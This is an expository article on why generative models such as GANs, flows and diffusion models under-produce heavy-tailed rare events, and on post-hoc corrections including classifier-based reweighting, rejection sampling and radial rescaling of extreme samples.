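# Correcting generative models after sampling, and their coverage of rare events

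## Why rare events carry much of the cost and why generators miss them

A generative model, or generator, is a trained model that produces new samples resembling its training data. The samples may be images, sentences, weather maps, river levels or daily stock returns. Historical records contain few severe floods or market crashes, and a generator can supply thousands of hypothetical ones. The generator's target distribution is the real-world distribution it should reproduce. A generator can match most of the target and still produce extreme events with the wrong frequency and size. One remedy is to retrain it. Another is post-hoc correction, which means any change to the samples or their weights after sampling, without retraining.

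Most generators of numerical data draw random numbers, usually from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), and use a neural network to turn this noise into a sample. Wiese, Knobloch and Korn (2019) describe this design in *Copula & Marginal Flows*. Families of generators differ mainly in how the network learns this transformation.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network, the discriminator, classifies samples as real or generated, and training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer do this reliably. The generator then makes each sample in a single pass. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses each training example into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the example from the list. The decoder produces new samples from fresh noise.

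A normalizing flow turns noise into data through a chain of invertible steps. Inverting these steps lets us compute the exact probability density the model assigns to any data point, and training makes that density as high as possible on the real data.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to real examples in increasing amounts. Sampling starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps, sometimes a thousand. Flow matching mixes a data point with a noise point, and the share of noise grows from zero to one along a path between them. The network learns the mixture's velocity along this path, and sampling follows the learned velocities from noise back to data.

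Language models are also generators, but they pick one word fragment at a time from a list of probabilities, so the argument below about smooth maps of noise does not directly apply to them.

### How cost concentrates in the tail

The bulk of a distribution is its common outcomes, and the tail is the rare ones beyond some high threshold. How much the tail matters depends on how fast probability falls as outcomes grow. Under a Gaussian distribution, probability falls very fast. About one outcome in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean, and about one in a billion lies more than six above.

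A heavy-tailed distribution has extremes whose probability falls slowly, roughly as a power of their size:

$$P(X > x) \approx c\,x^{-a}.$$

The power $a$ is the tail index, and a smaller index means more frequent extremes. The formal definition, which Lafon, Naveau and Fablet (2023) use in *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes*, compares two thresholds: given that an outcome exceeds $t$, the chance that it also exceeds $xt$ approaches $x^{-a}$ as $t$ grows. With an index of 2, an event twice as large is a quarter as likely, and this holds however far out in the tail the comparison starts. (Many papers report the reciprocal, $1/a$, under the name of shape parameter, and there a larger number means a heavier tail.)

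The Pareto distribution follows a power law exactly, which makes it easy to work out who or what bears the cost. Take losses with a smallest value of 1 and $P(X > x) = x^{-a}$. The worst fraction $p$ of events are those above the threshold $u = p^{-1/a}$. The average loss over all events is $a/(a-1)$, which is finite only if $a$ is above 1. Losses above $u$ follow the same law scaled up by $u$, so their average is $u\,a/(a-1)$. Multiply by $p$, divide by the overall average, and the worst fraction $p$ of events turns out to cause a share

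$$p \cdot u = p^{\,1-1/a}$$

of the total loss. For the worst 1% of events this is about 22% when $a = 1.5$ and about 46% when $a = 1.2$. As the index approaches 1, the share approaches everything. Exponentially distributed losses, which are light-tailed, give 5.6% for the same worst 1%.

A small share of disasters causes much of the total loss. The European Environment Agency estimates that weather and climate extremes cost the European Union about EUR 920 billion between 1980 and 2025, in 2025 prices. The costliest 1% of events caused 31% of this and the costliest 5% caused 63%, while the cheapest 68% together caused 5%. Solving the share formula for $a$ gives about 1.34 from the 1% figure and about 1.18 from the 5% figure. These values would be equal if the losses followed an exact Pareto law, so the losses do not follow one, but both values imply a very heavy tail. A generator that reproduced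 all other events correctly but never produced any of the costliest 1% would miss nearly a third of the total cost.

### Few examples and an average-case loss

A model that learns from data has few examples from the tail of the distribution to learn from. Among 10,000 training examples, about ten lie beyond the 99.9th percentile. Wiese and colleagues conclude that a network cannot learn the tail from such a small part of the sample and has to extrapolate it. The problem is worse in flood planning, because a worst-case assessment needs samples beyond the largest value on record, as Lafon and colleagues note.

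Data cleaning also affects which of the few extreme examples remain. Engel, Lee and Stillman (2026), in *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport*, worked with 3.6 million daily returns of companies in the S&P 500 share index. To remove false prices left over from delisted firms, they discarded every daily return larger than 95% in either direction. A cut-off at 100% would have kept 260 more rows and, in their test period, tripled the kurtosis, a statistic that grows with the weight of the extremes, from about 88 to about 263. Clipping returns at the 99.9th percentile lowered it to about 11. A generator trained on the clipped data would imitate a quite different tail, and nothing in the training would reveal the difference.

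A long record also doesn't help much if conditions later change. When Engel and colleagues randomly resampled returns from 1962–2004, without using a model, moves beyond three standard deviations occurred at only 0.38 times their 2005–2026 rate. A generator that faithfully reproduced the earlier data would have had the same shortfall.

Generators also miss rare events because of the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. It is usually an average over the examples, so the tail affects it only in proportion to its probability. Suppose a generator produces events beyond the 99.9th percentile half as often as it should. This error misplaces only 0.05% of the probability, so it barely changes the average. But if the cost of events follows a Pareto law with an index of 1.5, those events carry 10% of the total cost, and the generator leaves out half of that cost.

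Scores that compare whole distributions have the same weakness. Engel and colleagues trained generators on synthetic returns from a model they had calibrated to the S&P 500, then compared the output with real returns. Of eight methods, a continuous normalizing flow (a flow that moves noise along learned velocities) came closest by energy distance, a measure of the overall gap between two distributions. But its expected shortfall at the 1% level, the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes, was off by 63%. Plain resampling of the training data had a larger energy distance but a shortfall error of only 17%, so choosing by energy distance would have favored the method that was worse at estimating extreme losses.

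*Radial Tail Repair* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) points out that convergence proofs for diffusion and flow models typically assume some regularity of the target distribution and do not directly control tail probabilities.

### Why a map with bounded slope keeps the tail light

More data and a better training loss would still leave a cause that lies in the network itself. A function $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if

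$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

for every pair of inputs. In plain words, its slope never exceeds $L$. Networks built from linear layers and the usual activation functions have this property, because each layer stretches distances by at most some fixed factor and the factors multiply. Designers also want it, since a bounded slope keeps training stable.

*Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) proved that a Lipschitz map of light-tailed noise is light-tailed. Noise $Z$ is light-tailed if the expected value of $e^{\lambda \|Z\|}$ is finite for some positive $\lambda$. A power-law tail fails this condition for every positive $\lambda$, because an exponential outgrows any power. The theorem holds because a map $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies $|f(Z)| \le |f(0)| + L\|Z\|$, so if $e^{\lambda\|Z\|}$ has a finite expectation, then so does $e^{(\lambda/L)|f(Z)|}$.

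The paper also tests this on Real-NVP, an early normalizing flow. The estimated tail coefficient, which for a power-law tail is the reciprocal of the tail index, was 0.15 for the noise and 0.81 for the target. For the trained flow's output it was 0.15, the same as for the noise.

For Gaussian noise there is a much sharper statement, known as Gaussian concentration. In the one-sided form that appears in *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022), it reads

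$$P\big(f(Z) \ge \mathbb{E} f(Z) + t\big) \le e^{-t^2/(2L^2)}.$$

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a short proof, which first subtracts the mean so that $f(Z)$ averages zero and defines $M(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda f(Z)}$. The derivative of $M$ is $\mathbb{E}[f(Z)\,e^{\lambda f(Z)}]$, which is the covariance of $f(Z)$ and $e^{\lambda f(Z)}$. For Gaussian $Z$, an identity turns this covariance into an average product of the slopes of the two functions. The slope of $f$ is at most $L$, and the slope of $e^{\lambda f}$ is at most $\lambda L\,e^{\lambda f}$, so $M'(\lambda) \le \lambda L^2 M(\lambda)$. Integrating gives $M(\lambda) \le e^{\lambda^2 L^2/2}$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that $f(Z)$ exceeds $t$ is at most $e^{-\lambda t} M(\lambda) \le e^{\lambda^2 L^2/2 - \lambda t}$. Choosing $\lambda = t/L^2$ minimizes this bound and gives $e^{-t^2/(2L^2)}$.

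The bound does not depend on the number of noise variables, so a generator cannot get around it by adding up many small contributions. Oriol and Miot (2021) explain this with a geometric argument in *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks*. The region of noise space where $f$ is at or below its median holds at least half of the probability. Any noise point where $f$ exceeds its median by $t$ must lie at least $t/L$ away from this region. Whatever the region's shape and the number of dimensions, the probability that a noise point lies that far away is at most the probability that a single Gaussian variable exceeds $t/L$.

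With a slope bound of 5, the chance that a generator's output exceeds its mean by 50 is at most $e^{-2500/50} = e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. A Pareto variable with index 2 exceeds 50 with probability $1/50^2 = 0.0004$, or once in 2,500 draws. The generator cannot come close to that frequency, however well it fits the bulk of the distribution.

Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, proved versions of this result for GANs, VAEs and diffusion models. For diffusion models, they treat the many steps as a single Lipschitz map of all the noise that enters along the way. They argue that neither more training data nor a larger network removes the limitation, because the bound holds for any finite feed-forward network. Uniform noise does not help either. Wiese and colleagues observe that a network fed with it has bounded outputs. In diffusion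 models, sampling with ordinary Gaussian noise gives light-tailed outputs even when the network's estimates are exact, according to *From Global to Tail Convergence* (2026).

Experiments support this, although most are small. Tam and Dunson trained GANs and a diffusion model on 10,000 draws from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution, which has a tail index of 1. A sample of that size is expected to contain about one point at a distance of 10,000 or more from the centre. The generated samples matched the centre well but contained no outliers. A GAN trained on 4,096 days of returns of the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones index reproduced the correlation between the two, but its returns were far more concentrated than the real ones. *Annealed Lévy Diffusion via Gaussian Surrogate Reverse Dynamics* (2026) reports that increasing network capacity alone does not fix the sparse coverage of the far tail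 under Gaussian noise.

The theorem is about ever larger values, and with a large slope bound the problem may not appear at moderate ones. With $L = 50$ in place of 5, the bound on the probability of exceeding the mean by 50 is $e^{-1/2}$, about 0.61, which is too weak to rule out anything of interest. The bound falls below the Pareto probability only at an excess of about 234, a level that the Pareto variable passes about once in 55,000 draws. For diffusion models the constant may be larger still, because Tam and Dunson's bound multiplies the constants of all the steps. A thousand steps with a slope of 1.01 each give a product of almost 21,000.

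For an increasing map $T$ from one Gaussian variable to the target, Jaini and colleagues give the slope as a ratio of densities, $T'(z) = p(z)/q(T(z))$, where $p$ is the density of the noise and $q$ that of the target. For a Pareto target with index 2, the slope is about 13 where the target equals 10, about 90 where it equals 50 and about 2,500 where it equals 1,000. A network with a maximum slope of 100 could in principle reproduce this target past the 99.9th percentile and fail only farther into the tail. Engel and colleagues, whose whole argument rests on bounded slopes, concede that a moderate maximum slope is enough at the quantiles where banks usually measure risk.

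In that middle range, a generator can produce far too many extremes as well as too few, and the slope theorem permits the excess. Engel and colleagues drew 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions from a jump model of stock returns, in four versions of increasing severity. For each generator, they calculated the ratio of how often its samples exceeded three standard deviations to the true rate, so the correct value is 1. Flow matching's ratio was 1.12 and 1.01 on the two mildest versions and 4.88 on the harshest. A diffusion model's ratio rose from 1.32 to 48.7. Another flow, OT-Flow, produced moves beyond four standard deviations at a tenth of the true rate on the harshest version.

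The evidence that slope was the cause is weaker. The bound is compatible with both too few extremes and too many, the networks were small, and the theorem of Jaini and colleagues does not apply to the jump model, whose tails are heavier than a Gaussian's but lighter than any power law's. A safer reading is that steep maps are hard to learn, since the ratios also varied widely between training runs. A user who sees only the output cannot tell in advance whether a generator will produce too few extremes or too many, and a correction that can only lengthen the tail would not help a generator that produces too many.

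### Where to intervene

*Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks* (2026) traces the difficulty to the starting point, since all the common families begin with light-tailed noise and rely on the learned map to produce the extremes. The most direct response is to change training, by starting from heavy-tailed noise, changing the loss, or transforming the data. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) transforms the data, taking a logarithm before training and reversing it on the finished samples. The exponential in that final step has unbounded slope and sits outside the network, so the theorem no longer applies. Any change in training requires a new model, even where the old one already captured the bulk of the distribution correctly.

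A second option, called guidance, is to intervene during sampling. The user leaves the trained network unchanged but adjusts each sampling step of a diffusion model to make a chosen kind of output, such as a strong cyclone, more likely. This requires access to the sampling steps. Because guidance makes the rare event more common in the samples, anyone estimating its probability has to correct for the adjustment.

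Correcting a generative model after sampling requires only its samples, plus some real data or some knowledge of what a valid sample looks like. Five operations are available.

Reweighting makes some samples count more than others. A sample's importance weight is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution it came from, so a kind of event that is twice as common in reality as in the output counts double. Rejection keeps each sample with a probability proportional to its weight and discards the rest. In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, and Cherkaoui and colleagues describe earlier methods that estimate the ratio with a discriminator. Both reweighting and rejection can only use samples the generator produces, so neither can supply a rare event that is missing from the output. The generator in the worked example would need more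 than $10^{21}$ draws to produce one value 50 above its mean.

Moving samples means changing their values. This can put samples where the generator had none, which makes it the natural repair for a tail that is too short. But the choice of how far to move them depends on the same few real extremes whose scarcity made the tail hard to learn. Cherkaoui and colleagues, for example, fit a power law to the distances of extreme points from the origin and stretch the generated points outwards to match, but leave each point's direction unchanged. Any errors in the generator's directions therefore remain, such as too few storms that hit two regions at once.

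Projection replaces a sample with the nearest one that satisfies a known constraint, such as conservation of mass in a simulated flow. The constraint comes from physics, not data, so projection can be applied even when the data contain few extremes. But a set of samples can contain far too few extremes even if every sample obeys every conservation law.

Filtering discards samples that fail a test, such as language model answers that a safety check marks as harmful, or simulated states that no physical system could be in. It lowers the failure rate among the remaining samples if the test recognises the failures. It adds no samples to the tail, and may remove some if the test mistakes unusual samples for faulty ones. The number of fresh examples available to check limits how low a failure rate anyone can confirm afterwards.

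## Reweighting and rejecting samples with a classifier

Reweighting and rejection both rely on importance weights, which nobody can calculate exactly because the target distribution is unknown. A classifier trained to tell real samples from generated ones can estimate these weights. *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (Grover, Song and colleagues, 2019) used such a classifier to correct averages over generated samples.

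### From a classifier to a weight

Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of real and generated samples. For each sample $x$ it outputs $d(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. Let $p$ be the density of the target distribution and $q$ that of the generator. The standard loss is $-\log d(x)$ on a real sample and $-\log(1-d(x))$ on a generated one, so the expected loss at $x$ is proportional to

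$$-p(x)\log d(x) - q(x)\log\big(1-d(x)\big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $d(x)$ to zero gives $p/d = q/(1-d)$. The best possible classifier therefore satisfies

$$d(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}, \qquad \frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)} = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = w(x).$$

The odds that a sample is real are its importance weight. A sample with $d = 0.5$ gets a weight of 1, and one with $d = 0.8$ gets a weight of 4. If the training set contains $\gamma$ generated samples for every real one, the odds must be multiplied by $\gamma$ to give the correct weight.

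The weights turn an average over the generator into an average over the target. For any quantity $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f] = \int f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_q[w f] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i) f(x_i).$$

To estimate the probability of an event, let $f$ be 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. The derivation divides by $q$, so it is valid only if the generator can produce every outcome that contributes to the target average. To get samples instead of an average, one can draw a large batch and pick from it with probabilities proportional to the weights.

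Weighted samples carry less information than the same number of equally weighted ones. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) credits to Kish (1965):

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one sample has nearly all the weight. For example, if 9,999 of 10,000 samples have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is only about 120.

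### What the weights improved

Grover and colleagues first tested the method on PixelCNN++, which generates images pixel by pixel, and SNGAN, a GAN, both trained on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. They drew 10,000 images from each and calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated images. A lower FID means that the two sets are more alike. Weighting reduced the FID from 58.7 to 55.8 for PixelCNN++ and from 20.4 to 17.3 for SNGAN. The FID between two separate sets of real images was 5.2, so weighting closed about 5% of the gap for PixelCNN++ and 20% for SNGAN. On the Inception Score, which rewards recognizable and varied images, PixelCNN++ rose from 5.2 to 6.7, compared with 11.1 for real images. The authors interpret the remaining gap as a sign that the classifier is imperfect or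 that the generator misses part of the target.

Their next experiment used generated images as extra training data for a classifier of Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters with more than 1,600 classes and only 20 examples of each. The classifier was 66.0% accurate when trained on the real images alone. Adding generated images without weights left this unchanged, and adding them with weights raised it to 68.2%. The classifier reached only 44.8% when trained on weighted generated images alone.

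The last experiment used simulated robots. A learned model of how a robot moves can predict the total reward a control program would earn, but its errors accumulate over the 100 steps of a run. Grover and colleagues trained a classifier on single steps and multiplied the 100 step weights to get one weight for the whole run. For a swimming robot, the true reward was 36.7, and weighting changed the estimate from 100.4 to 25.7. For a humanoid learning to stand up, the true reward was 14,170, and weighting improved the estimate from 8,417 to 9,372 but raised its standard error from 28 to 375, because products of many weights vary widely.

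These results are good evidence that classifier weights can improve averages. But none of the experiments measured how often rare events occur or how large they are, and common outcomes largely determine all of the scores.

### Rejection and the bound M

Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, used the same ratio to decide which samples to keep. Let $M$ be the largest value that $w(x)$ takes anywhere. The rule is to keep each sample with probability $w(x)/M$. The density of the kept samples is then proportional to $q(x)\,w(x)/M = p(x)/M$, so they follow the target exactly. The share of samples that survive is

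$$\int q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{M\,q(x)}\,dx = \frac{1}{M}.$$

If some outcome is 1,000 times more common in reality than in the output, at most one sample in 1,000 survives.

In practice $M$ is unknown, so Azadi and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 samples and raised it whenever a larger ratio appeared. In a set of 20,000 generated samples, 98.9% had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of acceptance. To keep more, they shifted all the acceptance scores upwards. In their test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they set the shift so that a sample at the 80th percentile of its batch had a 50% chance of acceptance. Since no probability can exceed 1, a sample with a ratio 1,000 times higher than that one is accepted at most twice as often. The Inception Score rose from 62.4 to 76.1, while the FID improved only from 14.8 to just under 14.

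In their test on a synthetic target with 25 small clusters of points, rejection removed bad samples but did not increase coverage. It raised the share of samples close to a cluster from 70% to 90%, while the average number of clusters that the samples reached stayed at 24.8.

*Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (Verine, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for a user limited to $K$ draws per accepted sample, and shows that it is optimal for a wide family of distances between distributions. The rule keeps each sample with probability $\min(c\,w(x), 1)$, where the constant $c$ makes the overall acceptance rate $1/K$. This replaces $M$ with a lower cap, and the rule always keeps samples whose ratios exceed the cap. It cannot make rare samples much more common, because acceptance multiplies a sample's density by at most 1 and renormalizing then multiplies it by at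 most $K$. With five draws per accepted sample, an event that the generator produces once in a million draws can reach at most five in a million.

Turner, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*, avoid $M$ altogether. Their method builds a chain of samples. At each step the generator proposes a new sample $x'$, which replaces the current sample $x$ with probability

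$$\min\left(1, \frac{w(x')}{w(x)}\right).$$

Acceptance depends only on the ratio of two weights, so the method doesn't need to know the global maximum weight. The chain starts from a real sample, often runs for 640 steps, and outputs its final sample. If it never accepts a generated sample, it restarts from a generated sample so that the method never outputs real data.

The rule depends on the actual values of $d$, and a classifier can rank samples well even when its probabilities are wrong. Turner and colleagues therefore compared the classifier's probabilities with the true labels on held-out data and fitted a correction. With a standard GAN on CIFAR-10, the Inception Score was 2.88 without selection, 3.07 with rejection and 3.38 with the chain, using corrected probabilities for both. The acceptance rate fell as the classifier got better at separating real samples from generated ones.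 It was above 20% when the classifier scored a random real sample above a random generated one less than 90% of the time, and 10% when this figure was 95%.

The same paper gives a one-dimensional example in which the target has four clusters and the generator lacks the rightmost one. Some of the generator's samples still fall in that region, and the chain recovered the cluster from them, except for its far right tail. Rejection with shifted scores missed the cluster entirely. The length of the chain sets a limit similar to that set by $K$. If the generator produces an event with a probability of one in a million, 640 proposals include it with a probability of about 0.00064. If the event's true probability is 0.001, a chain of that length produces it too rarely, even if the chain never leaves the event after reaching it.

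### Current uses

Particle physicists use classifier weights in place of older corrections based on ratios of histograms, which work only for a few variables at a time. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a thesis on data from the ATLAS detector at CERN, uses these weights in an algorithm called OmniFold. *Functional anatomy of Pythia-Herwig differences with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) uses them to make the output of one collision simulator resemble that of another. Because a finite network only approximates the true ratio, the study tests the reweighting. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) describes other checks used in the field, including calibration, agreement between several separately trained classifiers, and comparison with independent simulations.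 Physicists comparing two simulators can also run both for longer to produce more rare events, which is not possible with data on real floods or market crashes.

*Know What You Don't Flow* (2026) points out that this approach assumes the classifier is easier to train than the generator. It also notes that experiments need unweighted events, so a weighted set requires a further resampling or rejection step.

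In image generation, researchers have begun to put the ratio back into the generator. Cherkaoui and colleagues describe earlier work by Kim and others (2023) in which the slope of a classifier's output adjusts each sampling step of a diffusion model. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, fine-tune flow models instead. They use $\log w(x)$ as a reward in reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the original model. The ideal solution has a density proportional to

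$$q(x)\,e^{\lambda \log w(x)} = q(x)\,w(x)^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. At $\lambda = 1$ this is exactly the target. Fine-tuning reduced the FID of one model, SiT, from 9.38 to 2.62. This is retraining and not post-hoc correction, but it has the advantage that the finished model produces unweighted samples at no extra cost.

The method does not solve the problem of rare events, because the ideal solution is zero wherever $q$ is zero. In practice, $\lambda = 10$ worked better than $\lambda = 1$, although it raises the ratio to the tenth power, so the ideal solution is no longer the target. At $\lambda = 20$ the samples covered less of the real data, and at 40 the model collapsed. The evaluation measured image quality and overall similarity, not the frequency of unusual images.

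### Why the tail is the hard part

Consider an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 that the generator produces once in a million draws. A batch of 10,000 samples contains no such event with probability $(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}$, or about 99%. The weighted estimate is then zero, whatever weights the classifier assigns. In the remaining 1% of batches, the event usually appears once. Its correct weight is 1,000, so the estimate is $1{,}000/10{,}000$, or 10%, which is a hundred times too high. The estimates are right on average over many batches, but no batch gives one close to the true probability. Collecting about 100 such events would take 100 million draws.

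The effective sample size does not show that an event is missing, because the weights in a batch without the event can all be close to 1, and the formula then returns nearly 10,000. Poor overlap can be identified from the computed weights if a few samples dominate, but not if the event is absent from the samples, so *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* is only partly right that the weights will reveal it. A better check compares the samples with real data. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends plotting the log ratios of both groups and looking for regions where the histograms do not overlap. Counting the event in both groups also works here, since 10,000 real observations would contain about ten occurrences.

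If the generator cannot produce the event, drawing more samples will not help. *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) points out that this missing-support problem affects both rejection and the Metropolis-Hastings chain, because every accepted sample comes from the region that the generator has learned. In the survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain that the density ratio does not exist in this case, and that the data can at most bound the target average, under further assumptions.

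Reweighting can also fail when the generator covers everything. Let the generator be a standard normal distribution and the target a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the weights is finite only if the average of $w^2$ is, and this average equals

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2] = \int \frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx = \frac{1}{\sigma^2\sqrt{2\pi}} \int e^{-x^2\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}-\frac{1}{2}\right)}dx.$$

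The integral is infinite once $\sigma^2$ reaches 2, a standard deviation of only 1.41 instead of 1. The weighted average still converges to the true value as $n$ grows, but rare, enormous weights dominate it and the usual error bars are invalid. Rejection fails even earlier, for any $\sigma^2$ above 1, because the ratio grows without limit as $x$ moves outwards and there is no finite $M$. With a power-law target and a light-tailed generator, the weights always have infinite variance.

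More dimensions make this worse. At $\sigma^2 = 1.5$ the average of $w^2$ is about 1.15, which reduces the effective sample size by only 13%. For 100 independent variables of this kind, the average is the unrounded figure raised to the 100th power, or about 1.8 million, so each effective sample takes about 1.8 million draws. Chen and colleagues give the same calculation for sequences, with time steps in place of variables. This helps explain the large standard errors in the robot experiment.

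Reweighting corrects the opposite error much more easily. If the target is narrower than the generator, with $\sigma^2$ below 1, no weight exceeds $1/\sigma$. Reweighting therefore suits a generator that produces too many extreme values, such as the diffusion model in Engel, Lee and Stillman's stock-return experiment.

All of this assumes correct weights, but the classifier has to learn them from very few tail examples. With 10,000 real and 10,000 generated training samples, the event in the example appears about ten times among the real ones and almost certainly never among the generated ones. The correct output is $d = 0.999$, for a weight of 1,000, while an output of 0.9999 would give a weight of 10,000. Over the ten examples, this tenfold error lowers the total training loss by about 0.009. The training data therefore hardly constrain the weight, and the network's architecture and regularization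 determine it.

Calibration checks can miss errors in the largest weights. Grover and colleagues sorted held-out samples into ten bins by the classifier's output and found good agreement with the true labels. But if the bins have equal width, the top one runs from 0.9 to 1 and contains every weight above 9. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites numerical experiments in which classifier-based ratios were severely biased when the two distributions overlapped poorly or the sample sizes differed.

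The classifier may also separate real from generated samples by some irrelevant flaw. If a flaw affects every generated storm, for instance, a classifier could give all of them weights near zero, including severe storms that are otherwise realistic. In the Omniglot experiment, the classifier gave very low weights to some reasonable characters, possibly because of flaws such as a tiny disconnected speck. Beltran-Velez and colleagues found that a classifier trained from scratch reached 95% accuracy on held-out images but gave the worst fine-tuned model of the four designs they compared. They solved this by giving the classifier only features from a pretrained image network. This removes many artefacts, but the method then cannot correct anything those features leave out.

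### What the standard remedies cost

Practitioners can reduce the effect of extreme weights in several ways, each of which adds some bias. Self-normalizing divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights instead of the number of samples. This cancels any error that multiplies all the weights by the same factor. The bias it adds is usually small and shrinks as the number of samples grows, if the weights have finite variance. In the example, the 1% of batches that contain the event would give an estimate of 9% instead of 10%, and the other 99% would still give zero.

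Flattening raises every weight to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which pulls the estimate back towards the uncorrected generator. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight of 1,000 becomes about 32. Even with unlimited samples, the estimated probability of the event would be around 32 in a million instead of the true 1,000 in a million.

Clipping usually means capping the largest weights. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) does this to stabilize spiky weights and describes the resulting bias as small. That may well be true for an average over common outcomes, but for a tail probability the bias can be most of the true value. If one sample in a million lands in the tail, a cap of 50 limits the estimate to 50 in a million. Grover and colleagues use "clipping" to mean setting a minimum weight, which keeps the classifier from nearly deleting samples. This leaves large weights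 unchanged but gives unrealistic samples too much influence.

Other methods limit the ratio from the start. The relative density ratio, which compares the target with an equal mixture of target and generator, cannot exceed 2. *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (2025) gives an example with normal distributions in which the ordinary density ratio is about 600 at $x = 4$ and close to 1 at $x = 1$. Its method gives points like $x = 4$ very little influence on the fit, which makes sense for a stable estimate of the bulk but means that the tail barely affects the fit.

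Grover and colleagues also measured the bias and variance of their remedies, using the average values of 2,048 image features. For PixelCNN++, the mean squared error was 0.0116 without correction and 0.0046 with self-normalized weights. With raw weights it was 0.0257, more than twice the uncorrected error. Self-normalizing only divides the raw-weight estimate by the average weight, so that average must have been well away from its correct value of 1. For SNGAN, flattening with $\alpha = 0.25$ gave the lowest error, 0.0011, compared with 0.0026 without correction. A floor of 1 raised the error to 0.0170. The best remedy therefore differed between two generators of the same kind of image, even though thousands of ordinary samples are enough to determine these averages.

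## Rescaling the extreme samples of a finished generator

Reweighting and rejection cannot supply an event that is missing from a generator's output, so correcting a tail that is too short requires changing the samples themselves. Radial Tail Repair, a preprint released by Cherkaoui and colleagues in October 2026, multiplies each extreme sample by a factor that depends only on its distance from the origin, and leaves all other samples unchanged. All published tests of it are by the same group.

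### Distance and direction far from the origin

The method relies on multivariate regular variation, which extends the power law from single numbers to lists of numbers. For example, one hour's rainfall in $d$ cities forms a list $X$. Its radius $R = \|X\|$, or distance from the origin, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries and measures the size of the event. Its direction $\Theta = X/R$ describes how the rain is divided among the cities. If two cities receive 30 and 40 millimetres, the radius is 50 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8).

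The list is regularly varying with tail index $\alpha$ if, for every $r \ge 1$ and every set $A$ of directions (apart from some with awkward boundaries),

$$P\left(\frac{R}{u} > r,\ \Theta \in A \;\middle|\; R > u\right) \to r^{-\alpha}\,H(A) \quad \text{as } u \to \infty.$$

Here $H$ is a probability distribution over directions. The limit is the product of a radius factor and a direction factor. Far from the origin, the radius therefore follows a Pareto law and is independent of the direction. For example, once we know that a storm is very large, knowing its exact size does not help predict which cities it hits.

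The distribution $H$ describes how extremes in different cities combine. If it puts all its probability on the coordinate axes, extremes occur in one city at a time, as Wan and Davis (2017) explain in *Threshold Selection for Multivariate Heavy-Tailed Data*. If it puts some probability between two axes, an extreme in one of the two corresponding cities may well come with an extreme in the other.

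This is a stronger assumption than a power law in each city, because all directions share one tail index. If some cities have lighter-tailed rainfall than others, $H$ gives no probability to extremes in those cities alone. The radius also does not separate local events from widespread ones. One millimetre of rain in each of 150 cities gives a radius of about 12, while a downpour of 10 millimetres in a single city gives a radius of 10. The method therefore treats the drizzle as more extreme, even though the downpour may be more dangerous.

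### Finding where the tail starts

The limit is a good approximation only beyond some radius, which the method has to find first. Most studies set this threshold at a high quantile of the radii. Wan and Davis observed that researchers had studied where the radius starts to follow a power law, but had hardly looked at where it becomes independent of the direction, so they proposed testing for independence directly.

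Wan and Davis use distance covariance rather than ordinary correlation, because correlation detects only linear relations between single numbers, and a direction in 150 dimensions has 150 components. Roughly, distance covariance measures whether samples with similar radii also tend to have similar directions. With unlimited data, it is zero only if radius and direction are independent.

Cherkaoui and colleagues judge the size of the distance covariance by shuffling the directions among the samples 100 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose distance covariance is at least as large as that of the original data. They repeat the test on 20 random subsamples and average the p-values. Lafon and colleagues, who describe the same test for their VAE, note that the average should be about 0.5 if radius and direction are independent and close to 0 if they are not.

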